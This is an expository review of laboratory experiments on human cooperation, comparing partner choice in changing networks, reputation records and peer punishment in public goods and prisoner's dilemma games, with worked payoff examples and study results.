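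Defectors in the slow networks faced little risk of losing a partner in any one round. Each neighbour had a 5% chance per round of being able to drop a defector in the slow networks and a 15% chance in the fast ones. For a defector with four cooperating neighbours, the chance that at least one could cut the tie was therefore 19% per round in the slow networks and 48% in the fast ones.

Rand said in the Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011) that defectors were twice as likely to start cooperating after others had shunned them. Some might have changed anyway. Jordan, Rand and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013) and found that defectors were more likely to switch when more of their neighbours cooperated.

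### Why cutting a tie beats defecting in return

If a cooperator has four neighbours and one of them defects, she earns 100 points by carrying on as before. If she cuts her tie to the defector, she earns 150 and the defector loses 100. Defecting in return would also take 100 from the defector, but it would take 100 from each of the three neighbours who had cooperated, and they might start defecting too.

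She would still earn the most in that round, 300 points, by defecting against all four. Cooperation makes sense only if it wins or keeps enough neighbours to make up for the points she forgoes. A cooperating neighbour is worth 50 points per round to a cooperator and 100 to a defector, so over time cooperators need more than twice as many cooperating neighbours as defectors have to come out ahead. This helps explain why 40% of the players in the fast networks were still defecting.

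People may have cooperated as much to attract new neighbours as to avoid losing old ones. In the early rounds of the fast networks, when new ties were forming quickly, a defector's decision to switch to cooperation depended less on what current neighbours were doing. The influence of neighbours grew as the network settled. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people surrounded by defectors cooperated anyway to win better partners.

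Being able to cut ties has benefits beyond helping people target defectors. In *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011), people played a separate game with each partner, so they could already respond to a defector without hurting anyone else. People still cooperated more when they could break ties.

### What a missing tie costs

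In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) let players choose whom to approach or drop instead of offering them a random pair. Either player could end a tie, but both had to agree to form one. Groups of 24 played a prisoner's dilemma for 12 rounds, starting with five neighbours each. Everyone could see every other player's actions from up to five previous rounds. The experimenters varied how often players could change ties (after every round, every third or every sixth) and how many they could change each time.

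When players could change partners at least every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, while it declined in fixed networks. Even one change every third round, or three in the whole game, made a significant difference. Players knew which round was the last, and cooperation collapsed as it approached.

Three changes per game is few compared with the slow networks of Rand and colleagues, where each player decided on roughly one tie per round and cooperation still failed. Those decisions concerned random pairs, however, and Wang and colleagues credit their stronger results to free choice of partner and the need for consent. Their game was also more favorable to cooperators, who lost only 1 point to a defector and gained 4 from another cooperator. In the 2011 experiment, the loss was as large as the gain.

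Players seldom dropped partners. Only 10% of changes to ties were deletions, and cooperators accepted about 40% of proposals from defectors. The payoffs in the table explain why. The first three rows give a player's points per round from a tie with a defector, and the last row gives the value of a new tie between cooperators.

| | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tie and cooperate | −1 | −5 |
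| Keep the tie and defect | 1 | −1 |
| Cut the tie | 0 | 0 |
| Add a tie with another cooperator | 4 | 4 |

Under the original payoffs, a cooperator who could make one change gained 1 point per round by dropping a defector and 4 by adding a cooperator. Players added ties as fast as they could, and when they could make several changes per round, nearly everyone was connected to everyone else by the fourth round. Cooperators could then drop a defector without giving up a new partner, but they still did not. Instead they started defecting, which earned 1 point from a defecting neighbour, while cutting the tie would have earned nothing, and defection spread.

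The modified payoffs made cutting the tie the best response to a defector. Cooperation approached 100%, even though the new payoffs also made cooperating riskier. In seven of the nine games that allowed changes, cooperation exceeded 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Deletions rose to 22% of changes. People seem to shut out a defector when having no partner is better than having that one.

The experimenters changed two payoffs at once, so it is unclear which mattered more. The participants were also unusually experienced. Only 108 people filled the 2,256 places in 94 games, so the average person played about 21 times, and newcomers might not have done so well. Exclusion does not always require an attractive alternative, since it also worked in the stag hunts with chosen neighbours, where even a bad partner was worth more than none.

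### How fast is too fast?

*Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) presents a model in which the faster individuals respond to the nature of their ties, the more easily cooperators replace defectors.

In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) tested nine rates of offering pairs a chance to change their tie, using 90 networks with 1,529 people. The payoffs were the same as in the 2011 experiment, and one randomly chosen member of the pair again made the decision. Around 65% of players cooperated at first. Cooperation held fairly steady when the computer offered changes to 70% of pairs per round, but declined visibly at 0%, 30% and 100%.

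When ties could change only slowly, players with few ties accepted almost anyone, including defectors. When ties could change very quickly, cooperators dropped defectors, but defectors kept restoring the ties. At the 100% rate, each side of a pair got to decide half the time, so if cooperators always cut these ties and defectors always restored them, half of all cooperator-defector pairs would have a tie after every round. Only 20% of all pairs had ties at the start. Some cooperators who could not get rid of defectors began defecting too.

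The best rate of partner change is probably not 70% everywhere, and Shirado and colleagues emphasize the shape of the curve more than the position of its peak. A rate of 30% was enough in the 2011 experiment but not in theirs, although the designs were very similar. The decline in cooperation at the highest rate probably depends on the rule for making ties. Cooperation did not suffer when Wang and colleagues let players change ties with all 23 others after every round, but in that experiment a defector needed the cooperator's consent to reconnect. Free movement between public goods groups had the same weakness as unilateral ties.

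### What players know about one another

A player who cannot see a stranger's record can drop a bad partner but has no way to pick a good one. Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015), in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, varied how many past actions players could see. According to a summary by Antonioni and colleagues, cooperation fell from 50% to 20% when players saw no record, but stayed between 50% and 60% when they saw three or five past actions. Showing five did no better than showing three. They also report that with longer records, cooperators linked up with each other more and kept their ties longer.

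Cooperation can depend on whose records people can see and whether they have to pay to see them. In an experiment by Gallo and Yan that Antonioni and colleagues describe, cooperation was about 30% when players saw only their neighbours' last five actions and 50–60% when they saw everyone's. Showing players a map of the whole network did not raise cooperation further. In an earlier experiment by Antonioni and others, cooperation could reach 80–90% when players could check a potential neighbour's last action for free, but ended at 40–60% when they had to pay.

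Most network experiments give people records and a choice of partners together, so they cannot show how much each contributes. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (2017) separated them by telling players nothing about prospective partners. Changing ties still increased cooperation, but only among people with a *prosocial* orientation, meaning a general concern for others' outcomes as well as their own. Records alone may do little either. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, had 156 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Those who learned the outcomes of every game in their group did not cooperate more than those who learned only their own. (Gossip, a common source of such information outside the laboratory, can also be wrong.)

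Antonioni and colleagues tested what happens when people can fake their records. Players saw how often each prospective partner had cooperated in the last five rounds, and in some games anyone could pay 4 points per round for each extra act of cooperation shown. A player who had cooperated once could pay 8 points per round to appear to have cooperated three times. A defector earned 10 points from each cooperating neighbour, so buying the two extra acts was profitable if it kept one such neighbour from leaving.

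About 40% of players regularly bought false records, mostly to appear average rather than outstanding. Overall cooperation hardly changed, but the cheats cooperated less than the honest players and earned more. The cheats earned about as much as people did when nobody could cheat, so the honest players bore the cost of the fraud.

### Better partners, and networks that do without choice

Dropping a defector helps little if the replacement is no better. Under Wang and colleagues' original payoffs, players had fewer and fewer cooperators to turn to as the end approached, and they chose to defect. In the experiment without records, networks made up entirely of prosocial people cooperated at rates researchers had not seen before in such networks.

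Steering people towards suitable partners can increase cooperation. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) studied 1,024 people in 64 networks and added simple computer programs to some of the networks. The programs used only local information and intervened in players' choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end.

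Fixed networks can sometimes sustain cooperation. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (2014) based its experiments on a theoretical prediction that cooperation can last if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours. In the 2011 experiment, the ratio was 2 and players started with about four neighbours, so its fixed networks were a poor setting for cooperation. In an experiment with 2,675 people, Melamed, Harrell and Simpson's *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (2018) also found realistic conditions in which people in fixed networks cooperated as much as those in changing ones.

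Arranging people in tight clusters is not enough to raise cooperation. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed groups of 24 in five fixed patterns, from separate cliques to a random network, and found no significant difference in contributions. Boero, Bravo and Squazzoni (2010), in *Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks*, ran a simulation based on the behaviour of 108 students in a game of trust. They found that the shape of a fixed network hardly mattered, but trust rose substantially once cooperators could drop free-riders and gain new ties.

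The high rates that Wang and colleagues observed are not typical. Riedl and colleagues reviewed the experiments on social dilemmas in 2021 and concluded that changeable networks mostly brought either small gains that left groups far from full efficiency or larger gains that, with one exception, did not last.

### Competition to be chosen

Barclay and Willer (2007) tested whether people give more when they must compete for a partner. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* describes three versions of their experiment. Each began with pairs of adults who could each donate between 0 and 10 dollars, which the experimenters doubled. A third person then joined one of the two for another game. The newcomer chose whom to join in one version, while chance decided in the other two, which differed in what the newcomer knew about the donations.

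People donated more when a newcomer could choose between them than when the newcomer only saw what they had given. Reputation alone cannot explain this difference, because their donations were visible in both cases. The chooser also need not repay the donor, since a productive partnership can itself be the reward, as *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) points out.

The effect of partner choice may depend on what the chosen person stands to gain. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022) found that people invested no more when others could choose them than when others could only observe them. The paper suggests that being chosen was much less attractive than in Barclay and Willer's experiment, where the chosen person went on to a game that came with fresh money. In the 2022 experiment, the chosen person entered a trust game in which the new partner could decide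 to send nothing.

People who are generous in order to win a partner may become less generous once the competition ends. After the newcomer has chosen, giving more than the rival brings no further benefit unless there will be another choice or the partner can still leave. Contributions also fell in public goods groups formed by mutual ranking when no more regrouping was due.

Partner choice may reduce some kinds of help. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (2025) separates help that people expect others to return from help they give because they have a stake in the partner's welfare, such as looking after a colleague they will depend on next month. As the title indicates, partner choice increased reciprocal help when others could observe it and decreased stake-based help when they could not. Frequent switching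 shortens relationships, and a person who may soon have a new partner has less reason to care about the current one's future welfare. Experiments that measure only observed cooperation would not detect this decrease.

### Who gets left out

Partners differ in both their ability and their willingness to give. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (2016) gives the example of hunter-gatherers, among whom successful hunters who share form more profitable relationships than those who do not. A generous hunter who rarely catches anything may have trouble finding partners.

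In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) built such differences into a public goods game. They divided 336 people into groups of eight, with two people of each of four types. Half the participants received 75 units to spend and the others received 25. Within each half, some were more productive, meaning their contributions generated more. The last column of the table shows what a partner would receive from someone who contributed everything, if the pair shared the proceeds equally.

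| Type | Units to spend | Productivity | Value to a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and productive | 75 | 1.7 | 63.75 |
| Rich, less productive | 75 | 1.3 | 48.75 |
| Poor but productive | 25 | 1.7 | 21.25 |
| Poor and less productive | 25 | 1.3 | 16.25 |

On these figures, a rich, productive player who contributes only a quarter of their units is worth about as much to a partner as a poor, less productive player who contributes everything. Someone choosing a partner for the highest return will therefore pass over a poor player who contributes everything for a rich one who contributes a fairly small share.

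People played the game in pairs for 24 rounds. In 21 groups they could say at the start of each round whom they preferred to play with, and in the other 21 the computer paired them at random. Nearly everyone wanted to play with the rich and productive players, who preferred each other, so the poor and less productive players were paired with whoever was left. People also cooperated less when they were paired with a less desirable partner, which widened the gap further.

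The rich and productive players earned more with partner choice than with random pairing, and the poor and less productive players earned less. *Partner choice in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, the researchers' summary, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.44 with partner choice, comparable to that of a highly unequal country. (The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything.) Some of this inequality existed from the start, because the units players received had a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

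If everyone contributes everything and pairs share equally, two rich, productive players paired together earn 127.5 each, and two poor, less productive players paired together earn 32.5 each. Pairing each rich player with a poor one would give all four 80. The total is 320 in both cases, so sorting by wealth and productivity only moves earnings from the poor to the rich. Partner choice can still increase the total if it makes people contribute more, but the people left out may not share in the gain.

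Better records would not help the poor players, because nobody doubts their willingness to cooperate. Bargaining would not help either, because a rich player would want at least 127.5 of the 160 that a mixed pair earns. That would leave the poor player with at most 32.5, which they could get with another poor player. They would have more to bargain with if they had a skill that the rich players lacked, or if the work needed more people than there were rich players.

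Partner choice can also produce inequality by rewarding behaviour that anyone could adopt. In the experiment without records, prosocial people earned more because they cooperated more and so kept their partners longer. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (2021) accordingly separates the spread of earnings from whether cooperators earn more. It also cites an analysis of nine network experiments in which records increased the spread in some, reduced it in others and made almost no difference in the rest.

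Nishi, Shirado and Christakis, in *Intermediate Levels of Network Fluidity Amplify Economic Growth and Mitigate Economic Inequality*, propose a moderate rate of partner change as a remedy. Their evidence comes from 90 networks with 1,529 people, the same numbers as in the experiment on nine speeds. The players were equally productive, so a moderate rate may do little for people who are avoided because they have less to give.

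Assigning partners helps those people more directly, as random pairing did in Stallen and colleagues' experiment, but it removes cooperators' protection against defectors. A team leader could compromise by rotating partners among everyone who has contributed a fair share of what they have, and excluding only those who have not. This would judge people by their willingness instead of their wealth, but the most productive members would earn less than they could among themselves, and might leave the team if they can.

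## Peer punishment in groups with fixed membership

Members of a group with fixed membership can't choose their partners, so they need another way to deal with free-riders. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) points out that cooperators who withdraw from a free-rider escape exploitation but also lose the benefits of the joint project. Peer punishment lets them stay and lower the free-rider's earnings without reducing the joint benefits. It usually raises contributions, but each fine destroys earnings, and researchers have long disagreed about whether groups end up better off.

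### Fining people one will never meet again

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiment on peer punishment in 2002. They used the four-player game in which everyone has 20 tokens and each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every member. After seeing the contributions, players could give up one token to take three away from someone else. The tokens were worth real money (Macmillan's textbook summary, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*). Participants played six rounds with punishment and six without, and the experimenters formed new groups after every round so that no two people met twice.

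Sigmund's 2007 review, *Punish or perish*, describes the results together with those of an earlier experiment by the same researchers. Contributions began at slightly over 50% of the endowment without punishment and close to 60% with it. They then declined without punishment but quickly climbed towards 100% with it. The highest figures come from groups that stayed together. In the earlier experiment, reported in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that 82.5% of people in such groups contributed everything in the last round with punishment. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of participants contributed nothing in the last round, depending on the treatment.

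In the 2002 experiment, when a free-rider reformed after a fine, only strangers benefited, not the punisher. Someone who wanted only tokens would therefore never have punished. Fehr and Gächter called the behaviour *altruistic punishment* and attributed it to anger at free-riders. Sigmund notes, however, that average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment.

The payoffs help explain why. A player who keeps all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 12. The other members must spend 4 tokens between them to cancel that gain, so the group loses 16. A full contribution would have added only 12 tokens to the group's earnings that round. The fine is worth its cost only if it leads the player to contribute fully for at least two rounds, or if the threat of it keeps others contributing.

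### Who pays for the punishment

In a group that stays together, punishing can be profitable for the punisher. Suppose a contributor spends 5 tokens to take 15 from a free-rider, who then contributes everything. The punisher gains 8 tokens in each later round. The other two contributors gain the same amount but paid nothing, so each of the three would prefer someone else to do the punishing. This second-order free-riding can also arise with exclusion. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that when the private benefits of punishing exceed its costs, punishment may spread at first but cannot exceed a modest frequency.

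Sigmund describes two evolutionary problems for punishers who get no private benefit from punishing. A few punishers among many defectors would have to fine nearly everyone, which would lower their own payoffs, so they would soon die out. Once punishers are common, people who contribute without punishing slowly replace them, as in Sasaki and Uchida's model, until too few punishers remain to keep defectors out.

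One possible answer is to punish those who fail to punish, but then someone must also punish those who let non-punishers off. Sigmund adds that experiments had found no evidence of such higher-order punishment. Henrich and Boyd's solution is conformity. Each further level of punishment is needed less often, so punishers lose less by it, until even a weak tendency to copy the majority can outweigh the loss. Conformity helps sustain punishment once most people punish, but it works against punishers when they are rare.

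Coordination helps rare punishers more. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles observe that people often join together to punish free-riders when it is cost-effective. In their model, people punish only if enough others are willing to join in, so a lone punisher avoids a fight they cannot win. Sharing the cost also lowers it for each person. In the four-player game, three contributors can cancel a free-rider's gain for 1.33 tokens each.

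Another approach lets people stay out of the game. Once defectors have taken over, joining a group is no longer attractive and people withdraw. A few cooperators who then meet do better than those who stayed out, and punishment can return with them. Sigmund describes models in which this cycle keeps cooperation and punishment dominant most of the time. The option to stay out helps punishment get started in these models, but groups with fixed membership lack that option.

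Reputation can reduce the need for fines. Sigmund describes an experiment that alternated a public goods game with rounds in which players could help one another. Refusing to help a known free-rider cost nothing, and people punished less when they had this option. They also directed more of their fines at free-riders, and contributions rose further.

Groups can also hand punishment over to a fund or a leader. In *pool punishment*, members pay into a fund for fines before they know who will free-ride. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (2012) compared this with peer punishment, and some of its games included fines for contributors who did not help to punish. A single tax covered these extra fines under pool punishment, while peer punishers had to pay for each additional person they fined. In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*,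 Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016) designed a system in which followers decide whether to support a leader, who can use the pooled money to fine anyone, including followers who gave no support.

Most of these answers need something besides punishment to get cooperation started. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (2021) argues more generally that models solve both free-rider problems together when another mechanism already favours cooperation, such as reputation, voluntary participation or a network of fixed neighbours.

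### Enforcing rules that help nobody

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows that people can stabilise any costly behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group, if they punish both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish rule-breakers.

In a simplified version of the argument, a rule costs each member *c* to follow. Every member of a group of *n* will pay *k* to fine a rule-breaker *p*, and will do the same to anyone who refuses to punish. Breaking the rule saves *c* and refusing to punish saves *k*, but either one leads to fines totaling (*n* − 1)*p*. If that total is larger than both *c* and *k*, everyone does best to follow the rule and enforce it, whether or not the rule benefits the group.

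In a group of four where each member would spend 2 tokens to take 6 from anyone who refuses, for example, a member does better to burn 10 tokens every round than to refuse and lose 18. While everyone complies, nobody spends tokens on punishment, so the wasteful rule looks cheap to enforce. The argument assumes that nearly everyone already follows the rule and does not explain how a group would come to adopt it.

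In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would enforce a wasteful rule. Groups of four played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In one version, each contributed token returned 0.25 tokens to every member, so contributing left the group's total unchanged. In the other, it returned 0.2 tokens to every member, so the group lost a fifth of every contribution.

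| Return to each member per token | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

In the wasteful version, the extra 2.7 tokens per round cost each person about 11 tokens over the game, before any spending on fines. High contributors did most of the punishing and low contributors received most of it, as in ordinary public goods games. Revenge was difficult because players did not learn who had fined them and their labels changed every round.

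Abbink and colleagues then showed the instructions for the wasteful version to new participants and paid them for correctly guessing how most others would judge each possible contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, even though this was best for the group. Some participants first saw the record of a real game with punishment, and those who saw more punishment condemned zero contributions more strongly.

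These participants probably brought the norm with them to the laboratory, since people rated contributions much the same way before seeing any play. They may have done so because contributing usually does help others in daily life. Without punishment, contributions fell as the game went on, and participants who had seen such a decline were less critical of giving nothing. Punishment therefore seems to have slowed the norm's decay. This effect is still harmful, though weaker than what is possible under Boyd and Richerson's theory.

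### When people punish contributors

Even where the norm is to contribute, people sometimes fine those who follow it. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The payoffs were those given above, and a player could spend one token to take three from another member of the group. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

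People in every city punished free-riders, with only small differences between cities. The cities differed far more in *antisocial punishment*, the punishment of people who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne and most common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, people punished these contributors as harshly as they punished free-riders.

With punishment, average contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative, compared with about 25% to 58% without it. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, and fines there did less to make low contributors give more. The second relationship had a correlation of −0.87 across the 16 cities. Someone who expects a fine even after contributing has less reason to contribute.

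Revenge probably accounts for some antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had fined them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects, and people who had received fines in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also found more of it in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. With one group of students per city, these comparisons can't separate a country's institutions from everything else that differs between places. They do show that an experiment in Boston or Zurich is a poor guide to what fines will do elsewhere. (Groups can limit the problem by voting on whom members may punish.)

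### Do groups come out ahead?

Punishing free-riders can be unprofitable even where antisocial punishment is rare. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 students in Boston play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3, depending on the version. Defecting took 1 unit from the partner. In some games, players had the third option of paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

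| Benefit to the partner | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Earnings per round without punishment | Earnings per round with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 52% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 43% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The earnings in the table follow from how often people chose each move. Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in earnings between games with and without punishment. Players punished in only 7.6% of decisions in the first version and 5.8% in the second, but each punishment destroyed 5 units in total, while each act of cooperation created only 1 or 2.

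In the games that allowed punishment, those who punished most tended to earn least. In the first version, none of the five highest earners ever punished. The winners usually responded to a defection by defecting themselves, while the lowest earners responded by punishing. To check whether the winners had just been lucky with their partners, Dreber and colleagues compared only how people responded to a defection, and the difference still appeared.

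The game made punishment less useful than it might be in a larger group. With a single partner, defecting in return affects only that partner, whereas a member of a public goods group who stops contributing hurts everyone. Defecting in this game also took a unit from the partner at no cost to the defector. Punishing took up the whole turn, so players could not cooperate or defect in the same round. The experiment gives good evidence that punishment adds little when people can withhold cooperation from one partner, but weaker evidence about groups.

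Dreber and colleagues acknowledged that punishment might raise earnings in longer games. Gächter, Renner and Sefton reported this result later in 2008 in *The long-run benefits of punishment*, which compared public goods games of 10 and 50 rounds. Punishment brought no net gain in the short games, but in the long ones, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not. Once members expected fines for free-riding, contributions stayed high and people rarely had to punish anyone, so over many rounds the groups recovered the cost of the early fines.

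### Paying people to punish

If groups punish too little because punishing is costly, they could pay someone to do it. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested this in a simpler game. One player received $20 and chose whether to keep it all or split it equally with a second player. An outsider, whom the choice did not affect, could then fine the first player $5 or $10. Some outsiders received a bonus for every fine.

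In a version played once by 950 people, adding an unpaid punisher made no difference to how often people shared. They shared less often when the punisher was paid.

In a repeated version with 668 people, paid punishers fined those who kept everything 72% of the time, while unpaid punishers did so 51% of the time. Paid punishers also fined people who had shared 23% of the time, compared with 8% for unpaid punishers. With a fine of $10, keeping the money was worth $5.70 more than sharing it if the punisher was unpaid and $5.10 more if the punisher was paid. Paying punishers therefore made keeping the money slightly less profitable, yet people shared less. Sharing dropped in the first round with a paid punisher, before people had experienced any fines from a paid punisher.

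Alam and Rai argue that people can't tell whether a paid punisher disapproves of selfishness or just wants the bonus, so they can't rely on sharing to avoid a fine. A further 994 people played with a programmed punisher that always fined those who kept the money and never fined those who shared, so participants ended up with $10 either way. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but it stayed lower among people who believed that the punisher was paid.

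Sharing increased when the rules allowed fines only against people who had kept everything, and it increased more when the punishers were paid. Fear of an undeserved fine is therefore part of the explanation, though the rule may also have made it clearer that people ought to share.

The players who stood to gain from sharing did not anticipate this. Alam and Rai told 399 players in the second role to choose the arrangement that would earn them the most. A paid punisher was the most popular choice, at 42.5%, followed by no punisher at 33% and an unpaid one at 24.5%. Choosing paid punishers who could impose large fines reduced the players' earnings by about 20% compared with having no punisher.

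These were two-person sharing decisions with an outside enforcer, so the result may not carry over to a work team that pays a member to watch the others. The result also concerns enforcers who get a bonus for each fine. A fixed salary would not give them a financial reason to fine innocent people.

### Testing 360 versions of the game

Each of these experiments varied only one or two features of the game, which makes it hard to tell why their results differ. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in April 2026) varied 14 features at once. With 7,100 participants and 147,618 decisions, it provides the best evidence so far on when punishment helps groups with fixed membership.

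Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds. Each contributed coin returned between 0.06 and 0.7 coins to every member. Games also varied in whether players could chat, reward each other, see how much the others had earned, see who had punished them or see how many rounds remained. Players could contribute any amount in some games and only all or nothing in others. Their coins started either in their own accounts (opt-in) or in the public fund (opt-out). The cost and impact of punishment also varied. For each combination of these features, the researchers compared games with and without punishment.

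The study had two waves. The first included 320 conditions, chosen to cover the possible combinations evenly, and usually ran each one once. The second included 20 new combinations, each with and without punishment, and ran every condition 8 to 12 times. The researchers used the first wave to find patterns and the second to check whether they held up.

To compare such different games, Alsobay and colleagues used *normalised efficiency*, which is

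(group earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) ÷ (earnings if everyone contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes).

A group scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes or rewards. Punishment can lower the score below 0. The measure is stricter than ordinary efficiency, which was 62.5% in the four-player game even when nobody contributed.

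| | Contributions without punishment | Contributions with punishment | Normalised efficiency without punishment | Normalised efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Second wave | 74% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment raised contributions but lowered earnings on average. In the second wave, efficiency fell less, and the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the four-player game, a fall from 0.71 to 0.63 would correspond to ordinary efficiency falling from about 89% to 86%.

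If nobody punishes or rewards, normalised efficiency equals the share of endowments that members contribute. A rise of 7 percentage points in contributions should therefore have raised efficiency by about 0.07. It fell by 0.08 instead, so fines destroyed roughly twice as much as the additional contributions produced. In Page and colleagues' fixed groups, punishment used up about two-thirds of the gain. The groups in the new study were also contributing nearly three-quarters of their coins without punishment, so fines had less room to increase contributions.

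The effects of punishment varied widely around the averages. Alsobay and colleagues grouped similar conditions into 20 clusters to estimate effects in the first wave. Punishment cut normalised efficiency by 44% in the worst cluster, from 0.78 to 0.44, and raised it by 43% in the best, from 0.56 to 0.80. In the second wave, the effects ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain.

These extremes probably exaggerate the true range, because the highest and lowest of 20 uncertain estimates are partly due to chance. Only about a third of the variation between estimates reflected real differences between games. Still, Alsobay and colleagues' tests indicate that the estimates varied more than chance alone would explain.

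### What predicts success

Alsobay and colleagues trained statistical models on the first wave to predict how groups in the second wave would do with punishment, using the features of each game and the efficiency of the groups that played it without punishment. The best model explained 53% of the variation across the 20 new combinations. They gave the same task to 53 academics and 500 other people. The average forecast explained 2% of the variation for the academics and 5% for the others, and none of the 553 forecasters beat the model. The size of the model's lead is uncertain because there were only 20 combinations to predict, but knowing the literature on punishment evidently did not help the academics much.

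To find out which features the model relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much its prediction error grew.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Effect on groups with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | Raises efficiency |
| Opt-out or opt-in | 18% | Opt-out helps if players can contribute any amount and hurts if it is all or nothing |
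| Any amount, or all or nothing | Between 11.5% and 18% | Depends on the starting point |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Longer games help only with chat |
| Seeing others' earnings | Between 4.6% and 11.5% | Weakens the benefit of longer games with chat |
| Rewards | 4.6% | Raise efficiency |

Chat was more than three times as important as any other feature. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that chat lets members agree on what everyone should contribute and when a fine is justified, and then divide up the punishing. Chat could therefore reduce both revenge and second-order free-riding. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

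Gächter, Renner and Sefton found gains from punishment in long games without chat, but in the new study longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk. Silent groups may need more than 30 rounds, the length of the longest game in the new study. Groups that talk can agree on a norm early, so a longer game gives them more rounds to benefit from it.

Seeing others' earnings reduced the advantage of long games with chat. Members may lose interest in enforcing a norm when they can see that free-riders or non-punishers earn more, or they may hold back because others can identify them and retaliate. Seeing earnings also made the opt-out arrangement worse in all-or-nothing games and less helpful in games where players could contribute any amount. Alsobay and colleagues have not confirmed an explanation for these combined effects.

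Surprisingly, the ratio of a fine's impact to its cost was the least useful feature for prediction in the new study, with an effect close to zero. Dreber and colleagues had let players remove 4 units for every unit spent because earlier work suggested that this ratio promoted cooperation best. Perhaps the social setting matters more than the strength of the sanction, or perhaps the model fit accidental patterns in the first wave. The finding covers only fines that removed between 1 and 4 coins per coin spent. Exclusion in the stag hunt experiment was much stronger, since a player could take 18 points from someone for each point given up.

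The participants came from two online platforms, so the study provides little evidence about the differences between societies that Herrmann and colleagues found. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), co-author Abdullah Almaatouq warns of a large gap between these games and real settings such as recycling or vaccination. Someone planning a system of fines should test it in the setting where it will operate.

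The 14 features did not include free choice of partners, and no participant could pick a group, leave it or vote to expel anyone. The model therefore cannot predict how punishment would work if contributors could leave a free-rider, or if unfairly fined members could leave the people who fined them.

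## Experiments that let people either punish or leave

Only a few experiments directly compare punishing a bad partner with looking for a new one, or let people do both. They show which option people use and what each achieves.

### The prediction from biological markets

Biological market theory, which Noë and Hammerstein developed in the 1990s, treats cooperating organisms as traders. Bshary and Noë write in *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics* that the theory assumes individuals exchange goods or services to their mutual benefit, compete with others who offer the same thing, and prefer the partner who offers the best rate of exchange. It therefore predicts that an individual will leave a bad partner if a better one is available, and will otherwise punish the partner to change its behaviour.

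Suppose ten rounds remain, and a cooperative partner is worth 2 points per round while a defector is worth nothing. A fine costs 1 point and has a 30% chance of making the defector cooperate from then on, so fining is worth 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 points on average. If 60% of the available partners cooperate, leaving for a random one is worth 12 points on average, so leaving is better unless the move costs more than 7 points. If only 20% cooperate, leaving is worth 4 points and fining is better. Fining the defector and then leaving is always worth 1 point less than just leaving, because only the defector's next partner can benefit from the fine.

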